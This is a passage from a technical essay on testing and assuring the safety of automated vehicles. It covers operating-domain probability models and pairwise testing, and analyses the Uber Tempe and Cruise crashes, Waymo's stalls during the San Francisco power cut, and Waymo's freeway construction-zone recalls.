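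A third measure checked whether the scenarios included each nearby vehicle. It reached 100% for vehicles directly ahead within 10 m, but was much lower for vehicles in other lanes, and no category included a vehicle two lanes away as a main participant. This gap is important because such a vehicle may move into the same empty space as the automated one. The measure can reveal the gap only because the drones recorded those vehicles. If a vehicle is missing from the recording, all three measures can still be 100%.

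### A probability model of an ODD

Coverage measures don't show how common each combination of conditions is, and developers can't calculate this just from how common each condition is. If it rains 10% of the time and is dark 30% of the time, it could be both rainy and dark anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time. Multiplying the two figures gives the right answer, 3%, only if rain is equally common in darkness and daylight.

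Wiesbrock proposes a model that includes these relationships. It uses a structured list of the objects and conditions in an ODD to divide the ODD into classes, and gives each class a probability. Specifying every combination by hand would be impractical, so engineers enter the overall frequency of each condition and describe how some conditions depend on others. For example, there may be fewer pedestrians when it rains. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Wiesbrock shows how to build such a model for driverless trains, with weather, track curves, signals and level crossings.

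Testers can draw random test cases from the model, so that common conditions appear often and rare ones seldom. They can also calculate how many cases they need. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 1% and the system's true rate is 0.5%. If the testers accept a 5% chance of passing a system with the 1% rate and a 10% chance of rejecting one with the true rate, Wiesbrock's formula gives about 2,600 cases. If the highest acceptable rate is one failure in a million and the true rate is half that, the formula gives about 26 million. Wiesbrock recommends generating many of the cases in simulation, because collecting and labelling that many real ones would take too long.

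Wiesbrock would keep dividing the classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. The rule is sensible because unrepresentative testing within a class would then do no harm. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can apply it systematically in practice, but argues that even a rough model is better than none. In earlier experiments on a simple example, rough models did give better results than a selection of tests that ignored frequency.

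The test results are still only as reliable as the model. If the engineers underestimate how often people walk on the track at night, even a perfectly random sample will include too few of those cases. They can check the model against recorded data, but rare combinations may be missing from the recordings as well.

### Factors that interact

The exposure formula allows factors such as rain and darkness to affect each other, as long as each combination is a separate part. The difficulty is the number of combinations, since ten attributes with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625. But there are only 1,125 pairs of values to cover, because the ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values.

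Pairwise testing takes advantage of this. Each test includes one value of every attribute, so it covers 45 pairs at once. Covering all 1,125 pairs takes at least 25 tests, and a well-chosen set needs only a few dozen. Testers can also cover all 15,000 combinations of three values, but this takes at least 125 tests.

Pairwise testing finds a fault reliably only if one or two values are enough to trigger it. Suppose a camera fails only when the sun is low, the road is wet and the car ahead is white. A set of 40 tests can cover at most 4,800 of the 15,000 combinations of three values, so it will probably miss this one. Pairwise testing is also reliable only if the system fails whenever the triggering combination is present. A learned system may fail in only 5% of such cases, and a single test would then probably miss the fault.

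Wiesbrock's main objection is that pairwise tests don't account for how common each combination is, so the share that a system passes doesn't estimate how often it will succeed in use. This is correct, but pairwise testing is still useful for finding faults because it gives developers a small, varied set of tests. They can use a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate.

If factors rarely made each other worse, developers could test them one at a time. The best evidence that they rarely do comes from robots that learn to handle objects by copying demonstrations. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) changed seven features of a simulated environment, including the lighting, camera position and table texture, first separately and then in all 21 pairs. They used three tasks and tested each trained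 system in 100 new environments for each change. In 16 of the 21 pairs, the success rate was within 6% of the rate for the harder change alone. Some of the other five pairs, such as new lighting combined with new objects in the background, were easier than the harder change alone.

Xie and colleagues also tested a real robot that picked up objects such as cans and crisp packets. It succeeded 91.7% of the time in familiar conditions, 80.6% with unfamiliar objects nearby, 52.8% with a new table texture and 50.0% with both changes. A new table texture combined with a new background gave 55.6%, slightly better than the new texture alone. They concluded that researchers can study such factors individually.

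The results from the real robot are weaker evidence than they appear. The three figures for the new table texture correspond to 19, 18 and 20 successes in 36 attempts, so they differ by at most two successes. If the new texture and the unfamiliar objects had each reduced the success rate by the same proportion together as they did alone, the robot would have succeeded in about 46% of attempts with both. That is only one or two successes fewer than it achieved, so the experiment can't show whether the factors add to each other's effects. The simulations are better evidence because they included many more attempts, but they tested only pairs of factors.

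These findings also concern robots that often failed. A combination of conditions that caused one extra failure in 10,000 attempts would not visibly change a success rate of 50% or 90%, but it could be the main source of risk for a car. Newer work on operating limits, including the ODDs that Christensen and colleagues calculate from data and the parking rules from Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, considers conditions in combination.

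Physical factors can compound, as on an icy slope where gravity cancels a car's braking. Testing ice and hills separately would suggest that both are manageable, but engineers can predict the effect of the combination from physics and test it deliberately. They often have no equivalent theory for choosing which combinations to test for errors in a learned perception system.

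## Hazards that no single part contains

Engineers can only test combinations of conditions that somebody has already listed. The list may leave out a hazard. Even if it includes every separate event, it may miss the danger of those events happening in a particular order, or of one cause affecting hundreds of vehicles at once. Failures on American roads in 2018, 2023 and 2025 are well-documented examples of these three problems.

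### Omission: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records how the car's software classified the pedestrian from moment to moment.

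The car was inside its ODD. Uber allowed tests in the area on mapped routes, at speeds of up to 45 mph (72 km/h), in any light and in weather without heavy rain or snow. The road was dry and had street lighting, and Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. But the pedestrian was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

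This omission mattered because the software predicted movement by giving most types of object a typical goal, such as continuing along the lane, but gave none to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still have used the pedestrian's measured speed to predict the crossing, but only if it had kept classifying the pedestrian as one, which it never did. The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software's classification then switched repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change, the software discarded its record of earlier positions. It therefore kept treating a person walking across the road as a new object that was standing still or, a moment later, travelling along the next lane.

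The car had enough room to stop. It needed roughly 42 m to stop from 72 km/h within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking, and it was still about 50 m away 2.6 seconds before impact. The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when stopping in time would have required harder braking than those limits allowed. It then suppressed braking for a second, a delay Uber had added to prevent violent stops for false alarms.

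Uber relied on a human operator to handle such emergencies, but the operator was looking down towards a mobile phone. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

Earlier driving had given little warning. If every trip covered the whole 11.2-mile loop, 50,000 trips would come to about 900,000 km. By the calculation for failure-free testing, driving that far without a particular kind of crash would show only that such crashes happened less than about once in 300,000 km. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, but had not hit a pedestrian in any of them.

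### Sequence: the Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged them about 6 m. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the causes, and Cruise (2024) filed a partly redacted copy of Exponent's report with a California regulator.

The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver had set off side by side at a green light. A pedestrian crossing the far side of the junction against the signal walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 35 km/h without braking first and threw them into the Cruise car's lane. The table gives the software's interpretation of each stage, timed from when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

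| Time (seconds) | Event | Software's interpretation | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian | Neither will enter the car's path | Continues at 28 km/h |
| −0.25 | The pedestrian is lying in the car's lane | Something occupies the space ahead | Starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian | The collision is on the side of the car | Brakes to a brief stop |
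| 1.8 | The pedestrian is under the car | The car must move to the outermost lane | Drives forward, reaching 12 km/h |
| 5.8 | The car is dragging the pedestrian | The wheels' rotation doesn't match | Begins an immediate stop |

Most of these responses would be sensible in the situation the software had inferred. A car should usually keep going if nothing in the next lane is about to enter its path. After a minor side collision, pulling over is often safer than staying in a lane of moving traffic. The car could therefore have passed a test of the pullover that began with a real side collision.

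Errors at one stage affected the next. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for the effects of such a collision when planning the Cruise car's path. After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software tracked the tumbling pedestrian only intermittently. Just before the Cruise car's own impact, its lidar (laser) sensors could detect little except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. Using this poor information, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop if it had identified a frontal collision.

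A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pullover was supposed to end, but the map had the wrong label for the lane's edge. With either the correct point of impact or a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was. It finally stopped because of the mismatch between its wheels, without identifying the person underneath.

Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. To avoid the impact completely, the car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds beforehand, about when the pedestrian landed in its lane. But Exponent also concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. The car's clearest failure was therefore what it did after the first collision.

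Separate tests can miss this kind of failure even if their averages are accurate. Suppose the software misjudges the location of one in 1,000 frontal collisions with pedestrians, but half of those in which the pedestrian is already on the ground. The higher rate applies after another vehicle has knocked someone down. To find it, testers have to begin the second event with the pedestrian and the car's sensors as the first event left them.

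The proof by Bozga and Sifakis avoids this problem by showing that each control step leaves the vehicle in a safe state for the next, but it assumes accurate perception. Road testing couldn't fill the gap either. The crash was the first in which a Cruise vehicle injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving, so the company had no earlier case on the road to show how its cars behaved after hitting someone.

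### Common cause: the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, had prepared its vehicles for dark signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many vehicles asked for confirmation at once that a backlog developed, and some of those waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

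Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages during the outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that each lasted at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says people had to retrieve vehicles manually in at least 63 cases. At least three vehicles directly hindered the emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and firefighters were blocked on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

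The outage also made it harder to deal with stopped vehicles. It disrupted mobile networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), and remote help depends on a connection. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*), and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold (KTVU; KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Developers who treated the dark signals, the slow answers and the busy hotline as independent failures would have greatly underestimated the chance of all three happening together.

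A calculation with illustrative figures shows why a response that works at one junction can fail at hundreds. Suppose each vehicle in the affected area requests confirmation once every 20 minutes of driving, and 20 remote workers each take one minute to answer a request. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. If the outage affects 100 vehicles, about five requests arrive each minute, and each vehicle stops for little more than the minute an answer takes.

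If the outage affects 600 vehicles, the workers can answer each of them only once every 30 minutes. A vehicle then drives for 20 minutes and stands still for 10, so a third of the vehicles are stationary at any moment. In general, once the workers are fully occupied, the average length of a stop is:

stop = (vehicles × minutes per answer / workers) − minutes of driving between requests

| Vehicles affected | Minutes per answer | Average stop | Vehicles stopped at once |
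|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | About 1 minute | 5 |
| 300 | 1 | About 1 minute | 14 |
| 600 | 1 | 10 minutes | 200 |
| 600 | 2 | 40 minutes | 400 |

Doubling the number of affected vehicles from 300 to 600 increases the number standing still about fourteenfold. The last row shows what happens if poor connections also double the time each answer takes. The calculation leaves out the traffic jams that stationary vehicles cause, which would make matters worse. Yet a developer who tested a dark signal at one junction would, in every case, see the vehicle correctly stop, ask and then cross safely.

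Nobody outside the companies can replace these figures with real ones. Waymo (2026) says that in February it had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. But Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often these workers intervene.

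Waymo introduced its confirmation checks when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked in smaller outages. This fits the calculation, because success with 100 or even 300 vehicles gives almost no indication of what happens with 600. Philip Koopman, one of the researchers who proposed micro-ODDs, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Dividing the environment by road conditions would easily miss this hazard, because the number of other vehicles waiting for help is not a feature of the road.

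### Adding the missing hazards

Developers can repair all of these failures once they understand them. Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the classification changes. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This repair is better than adding a part for "pedestrians away from crosswalks" because it should also help with other moving objects that the software can't classify consistently.

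A second safety system can also help if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations modelled perfect sensors, so they probably overstate the benefit.

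After the Cruise crash, developers could add a part for collisions with people who are already on the ground. A broader rule would keep the car still after any impact until the car or a remote worker has established that nobody is underneath. Developers wouldn't have to foresee how the person got there. But the rule would leave some cars standing in traffic after harmless knocks, and it could produce another backlog if many cars had to wait for remote workers.

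A cautious action by one vehicle can therefore become a hazard when hundreds do the same thing. Waymo responded to the power cut by giving its vehicles information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In the illustrative calculation, halving the frequency of requests for help would reduce stationary vehicles from 200 to about 15. But a vehicle that makes fewer requests must make more correct decisions by itself, so the developers need new evidence about how safely it crosses without help.

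Developers can also impose a constraint on the whole fleet. For example, they could allow no more vehicles to operate in a district than the remote workers could help if every signal failed. With the figures above, that limit would be about 420 vehicles. A fleet-level constraint needs its own tests, such as simulations of hundreds of vehicles losing signals and connections at the same time.

Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, describes proposed federal standards of this kind, intended to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. A standard that specifies the outcome has an advantage over one that lists causes, since it applies whether a power cut, an earthquake or a software fault stops the vehicles. The company still has to show that its fleet can meet the standard in all of these situations.

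San Francisco's next major disruption came on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to the city for fireworks and Waymo vehicles again contributed to gridlock. Some idled until their batteries ran out and then blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Information about power cuts would not have prevented this disruption, which had a different cause.

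ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to require proof that autonomous vehicles can handle large incidents. Lurie also cited reports that the manual overrides meant for public safety staff had not worked as designed. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events.

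### Catalogues of hazards

Developers can find some missing hazards before they cause accidents. *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) presents a method for cataloguing dangerous road conditions. Analysts combine a list of things found on or near roads with a list of words for what might be wrong with them. "Malfunctioning" and "traffic lights" give one hazard, and "exploding" and "manhole" give another. The second is less far-fetched than it sounds, since New York's fire department sent crews to nearly 4,000 manhole explosions between 2009 and 2018, or roughly one a day.

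Czarnecki then searches public videos and photographs for examples, which often reveal further hazards. This works well because people tend to share recordings of unusual events, and drivers with dashboard cameras far outnumber any company's test cars. The catalogue now contains 347 conditions, with 893 videos and 344 images. Only about 100 of the conditions, less than a third, came from the initial combinations of words, even though Czarnecki had help from two large language models. The other 250 or so came from the recordings.

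A catalogue like this would probably have helped with the Tempe crash, since pedestrians often cross away from crosswalks and engineers can easily record examples. It is less useful for sequences of conditions. In one of Czarnecki's videos, a lorry loses control after a tyre bursts, and 11 of the catalogued conditions occur in less than four seconds. If order matters, 347 conditions can form about 120,000 sequences of two and 41 million sequences of three. Most are impossible or harmless, but somebody has to decide which ones to test.

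The catalogue is also weak on common causes that involve the automated vehicles. Most of its examples come from human driving, and human drivers don't depend on the same remote workers when a traffic light goes dark. Czarnecki lists malfunctioning traffic lights as a hazard, but developers could test that condition thoroughly and still miss the backlog. They would also need to examine what their vehicles share, including software, maps, mobile networks and staff.

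### Why monitoring cannot complete the list

Monitoring vehicles in use can reveal hazards that neither analysts nor other drivers have recorded, and there are more opportunities to do this as fleets grow. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles keep meeting unexpected situations as the company deploys them to 15 US cities. In November, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways after encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

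But operators can learn only from what somebody records and shares. San Francisco told the state regulator that the city's records could not fully show how the stalled vehicles had affected emergency response. At the city's hearing in March, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic. Report counts can also be misleading. The 1,593 stoppages during the power cut provide a lot of information about one outage, but they aren't independent tests of how the fleet responds to emergencies.

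Even with good records, a company that finds no new hazards can't conclude that none remain. By the same calculation as for Uber's test route, 10 million km without a new type of hazard would show only that new types appear less than about once in 3.3 million km. A fleet driving 100,000 km a day could still encounter one about every 33 days. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, but the rate can change when the company enters a new city, changes its software or adds enough vehicles to overload something they share.

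Operators can instead estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new type. A standard method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of types that have occurred exactly once by the total number of incidents. Uber's 37 incidents before the Tempe crash included 25 rear-end collisions, 8 sideswipes, 2 cases of vandalism, 1 collision with a bollard and 1 with a parked car. Two types had occurred once, so the estimate is 2/37, or about 5%. The estimate depends on how the types are defined, and would be zero if the last two both counted as "hitting a stationary object". It also doesn't measure how serious a new type of incident would be, such as the Tempe crash, which killed a pedestrian.

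## How far autonomous vehicles have been built up part by part

Waymo's robotaxi service is the most extensive attempt so far to widen an ODD one part at a time. The company opened driverless rides to the public in 2020 in the suburbs of Phoenix, where the streets are wide and it rarely rains, and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. It carried the public only on ordinary streets for five years before adding freeways. Within six months of adding them, its cars were driving into lanes closed for construction.

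### How Waymo adds roads and weather

Waymo expanded onto freeways in stages. It began driverless freeway tests in Phoenix in January 2024 with its employees as passengers. In November 2025, it offered freeway rides to select customers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to ABC11's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025).

Starting with few riders limits the harm a fault can do, but it also means the cars encounter fewer unusual situations. A fault that appears once in 10,000 freeway trips would probably not appear in the first 5,000.

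Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company prepares to add snow to the conditions its cars drive in. Engineers first divide "snow" into more specific conditions, such as a light dusting, a whiteout, slush, icy patches and roadside snowbanks. They then adapt the driving system, test it, and set limits on when the cars may run in each place. They test on public roads, on closed tracks where the car can safely lose its grip on ice, and in simulation. One simulation recreated a once-in-a-century snowfall in New Orleans.

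This partly resembles the micro-ODD proposal, because the car distinguishes snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface and changes its speed and braking to match. But Waymo uses one driving system everywhere and doesn't prove a safety property for each surface. Its account also gives no error rates for recognising ice, though much of the risk would probably come from those errors.

By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow and more than 100 million miles without a driver. The driverless miles are good evidence of how well the cars recognise cyclists or obey traffic lights, but weak evidence of how well they brake on ice, because nearly all of those miles were in cities where it seldom snows. The snow miles are useful for training but too few to measure the rate of serious crashes in snow.

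### Two permits in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and in what conditions a company may run driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether those cars may carry passengers.

On 21 November 2025, the DMV approved a much larger ODD for Waymo. CBS News reports that until then the company could operate in Northern California only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose, and in Southern California mainly within the Los Angeles city limits. A CPUC map of the northern area shows the expansion in lighter shading.

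Waymo also needed approval for an updated passenger safety plan. It applied in January 2026, and in May it added information about keeping unaccompanied children out of its cars and protecting riders during disruptions. CPUC (2026) approved the plan on 14 August, nearly nine months after the DMV's decision. The same application covered a new vehicle, the Ojai.

A map can define precisely where a car may go, and the car can easily detect when it is near the edge of that area. However, a lane closed for one night looks the same on such a map as an open one.

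California also rewrote its rules in this period. The regulations in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require a company to test with a safety driver and then without one before it applies to deploy commercially. Each phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also prepare a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations.

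The mileage requirement is a basic check. A car that completed 50,000 miles without a crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that it crashes less often than about once every 17,000 miles. Most of the argument therefore has to come from the safety case.

The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions without banning it. Local emergency officials can also close an area temporarily, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. This should help fire crews, but an ODD boundary can now appear around a moving car. If 100 robotaxis are in the area, they may all leave by the same few streets.

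### The freeway closures

The first incidents were six events in Phoenix in April, when Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo described them in a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

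The filing says the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo doesn't specify these hazards, but a car could plausibly change lanes to avoid slow traffic and treat the gap between two cones as a way through. Better cone recognition alone would not fix that, because the car might recognise the closure and still enter it.

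The June update therefore improved recognition, gave construction zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and allowed remote workers to help more if a car entered one. Public freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

The problem returned in the autumn.

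| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software and starts returning to freeways |
| 29 July | Public freeway rides begin to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
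| 9 November | Three cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | The DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from California freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles |

The dates and autumn counts come from the second recall filing, which Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describe. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, says three cars entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November, whereas the filing dates three entries to 9 November. If these were separate incidents, the Burlingame cars presumably belong among the earlier eight, but the filing's total is 11 in either case.

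On 6 November, a Waymo car also tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. It moved briefly onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it. The DMV cited both this incident and the construction zones when it restricted Waymo's permits.

A DMV spokesperson told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department said the new incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions in response to the May entries. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains that the order covers both commercial service and driverless testing.

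Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips everywhere it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these places as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Service on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. Before lifting the restriction, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, and it has given no timetable.

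None of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury. A regulator that looked only at crashes would have had no reason to act until a car hit a worker. Entries into closed lanes are more common than such crashes, so they give earlier warning.

Like the stoppages during the San Francisco power cut, though, these entries aren't independent tests. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure, and 15 of the 24 entries described in Waymo's two filings happened on three days.

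This also makes it hard to show that a fix works. Eleven entries in 40 days is about one every four days. Even if the entries were independent, the fleet would need about 11 days without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 109 days to show that it had fallen by 90%. Waymo could learn faster by sending cars with human drivers to many different closures. If the software handled 300 correctly, its failure rate at similar closures would probably be below 1%. But a large fleet may pass hundreds of closures in a few days.

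### What the freeway ban could and could not remove

The ban shows an advantage of building up an ODD in parts. Waymo had run a service without freeways for years, so it could return to one quickly. Its cars can recognise the boundary from a map and choose routes that don't cross it. Waymo did not have to shut down its street service, for which it had far more evidence.

However, withdrawing a part changes exposure elsewhere. At the illustrative rates used earlier (0.2 crashes per million km on dry motorways and 2 on city streets), a 20 km trip with 16 km on a motorway and 4 km on city streets has a risk of 11.2 crashes per million trips. Driving all 20 km on city streets raises the risk to 40. Motorway crashes tend to be more severe, so total harm could still fall, but a regulator can't assume it will.

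The ban also covered much more than the hazard, since nearly all freeway driving takes place in open lanes. Parts of an ODD that appear on a map are easy to remove, but Waymo couldn't withdraw only construction zones because a car has to recognise one before it can stay out. The cars had trouble detecting or responding to these zones, so the DMV had to remove freeways entirely.

"Freeway" describes a road's permanent features, which a closure overrides. A lane that is safe at 100 km/h in the afternoon may contain workers and parked machinery that night. Street closures can have the same cones, signs and workers. Engineers had long known about temporary roadworks, and the standard lists from BSI and ISO include them. The problem was therefore mainly that "freeway" was too broad a part to show where the software was weak, rather than that a list lacked an entry.

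Developers could treat closures as a separate part covering all types of road, and evidence from streets would then help with recognising cones. But Waymo's filing suggests that the response to other freeway hazards was also at fault, and tests on streets would probably not reveal that. Developers need to test closures on freeways, as well as closures and freeways separately.

Two other recalls in 2026 involved conditions that weren't confined to one type of road. On faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane that they couldn't safely cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and NHTSA records that all affected cars had these changes by 20 April. The hazard depended on both weather and road speed, so a part of the operating environment defined only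 by rain or only by fast roads would not have been precise enough.

Waymo filed the other recall on the same day as the second freeway recall, because its cars did not stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand. Rivers reports that Waymo had already corrected this in software. The hospital shuttle's developers faced the same difficulty, which can arise on any road where a traffic light fails.

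### What Waymo's crash rates show

Potter reports that Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers over the same distance.

The comparison depends on how many crashes human drivers would have had. In a 2025 analysis of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers estimated this from police-reported crashes in the same metropolitan areas, leaving out freeway crashes because Waymo's passenger service did not yet use freeways. They found that Waymo's vehicles had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than estimated for human drivers.

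These differences are so large that only a very poor choice of comparison could explain them, but there are still reasons for caution. People don't report every minor crash to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many are missing. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is a reasonable standard for judging whether robotaxis improve on current traffic, but an easy standard for a sober driver in a new car to meet. Waymo also chooses where and when its cars run, and its researchers can adjust for only some of those choices.

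The overall figures can't show whether every part of the ODD is equally safe. Suppose freeways account for 5% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had. If Waymo were no better than humans there but had 86% fewer injury crashes on streets, its overall reduction would still be about 82%. Separate figures for each road type would reveal the difference, but they would be much less precise for freeways, where the public service has run for only part of a year.

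Death rates are even harder to measure. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, and it would have to drive that far on freeways alone to show the same for freeways.

### Which evidence survives an expansion

When a company expands to a new city, its developers can record which conditions each piece of evidence depends on and check which of those conditions the expansion changes. This is a middle course between repeating every test, which would make expansion very slow, and repeating none, which would mean relying on evidence from a different environment.

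Suppose a test shows that a car detects a pedestrian in dark clothing at 50 m. Braking at 0.7 g, the car needs about 27 m to stop from 70 km/h, so the test supports the claim that it can stop in time on streets with that limit. From 105 km/h it needs about 62 m, not counting response time, so the same result does not support the claim at that speed. The developers need either a longer detection range or a lower speed.

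Different expansions affect different evidence:

| Change | Evidence that may carry over | Evidence that needs renewing |
|---|---|---|
| A new city with similar weather | Braking, sensor range, response to pedestrians | Local signals and road layouts, exposure to each part |
| Freeways | Recognition of vehicles and signs | Detection distance, merging, lane closures, safe places to stop |
| Snow | Knowledge of road layouts and traffic rules | Braking, sensor cleaning, lane detection, other drivers' behaviour |
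| A new vehicle | Hazards, scenarios, exposure | Braking, sensor positions, backup equipment |
| A software update | Test designs and recorded scenarios | Any result that the update could change |

The last row is easy to neglect because the ODD stays the same. Waymo's June update made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. That should make entering one less dangerous, but a false alarm could make a car slow suddenly in fast traffic. A sensible retest would therefore include ordinary freeway driving as well as closures.

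Reusing software can also carry a fault into new vehicles. The first freeway recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, the only one then capable of driverless freeway trips. The second covered the fifth and sixth generations, and Wilkins reports that the autumn incidents involved both. The sixth generation has different sensors, but its developers couldn't assume these would solve a problem that lay partly in how the software set priorities.

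Checking recorded conditions misses assumptions that people made without noticing. On a quiet street, for example, stopping in the lane is usually acceptable when a car can't handle a situation. Evidence about street driving may depend on this unrecorded assumption, which becomes apparent only when the same car has to stop on a freeway. Developers who plan an expansion therefore need a new hazard analysis as well as a check of the old evidence.

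### Trucks on fixed routes

Aurora, an American developer of driverless trucks, divides its environment more finely than Waymo does. In spring 2025, it began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston after completing a safety case for that route. At first, the trucks ran only by day and in good weather. Aurora added night driving that summer and a second route, from Fort Worth to El Paso, in the autumn.

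A fixed route removes much of the open context. Engineers can inspect every junction, bridge and slip road, and find places where a truck could stop. With two routes, day and night, and dry and wet weather, there are only eight combinations to approve. A company can start with the one with the most customers and the fewest hazards.

The evidence is also easier to interpret, because a truck that drives the same road hundreds of times produces a lot of data about that road. California's 500,000-mile requirement for heavy trucks would take about 2,100 one-way trips on a route as long as the one from Dallas to Houston. But those trips could be very similar. They would show little about another route and might include only a few road closures or police stops.

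The vehicle itself also matters to the argument. Within weeks of Aurora's launch, the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, asked for a person in the driver's seat because the truck contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed to an observer but maintained that its system didn't need one. Approval of a route and its conditions did not mean that everyone involved accepted the case for the whole truck.

### A motorway system that few people could use

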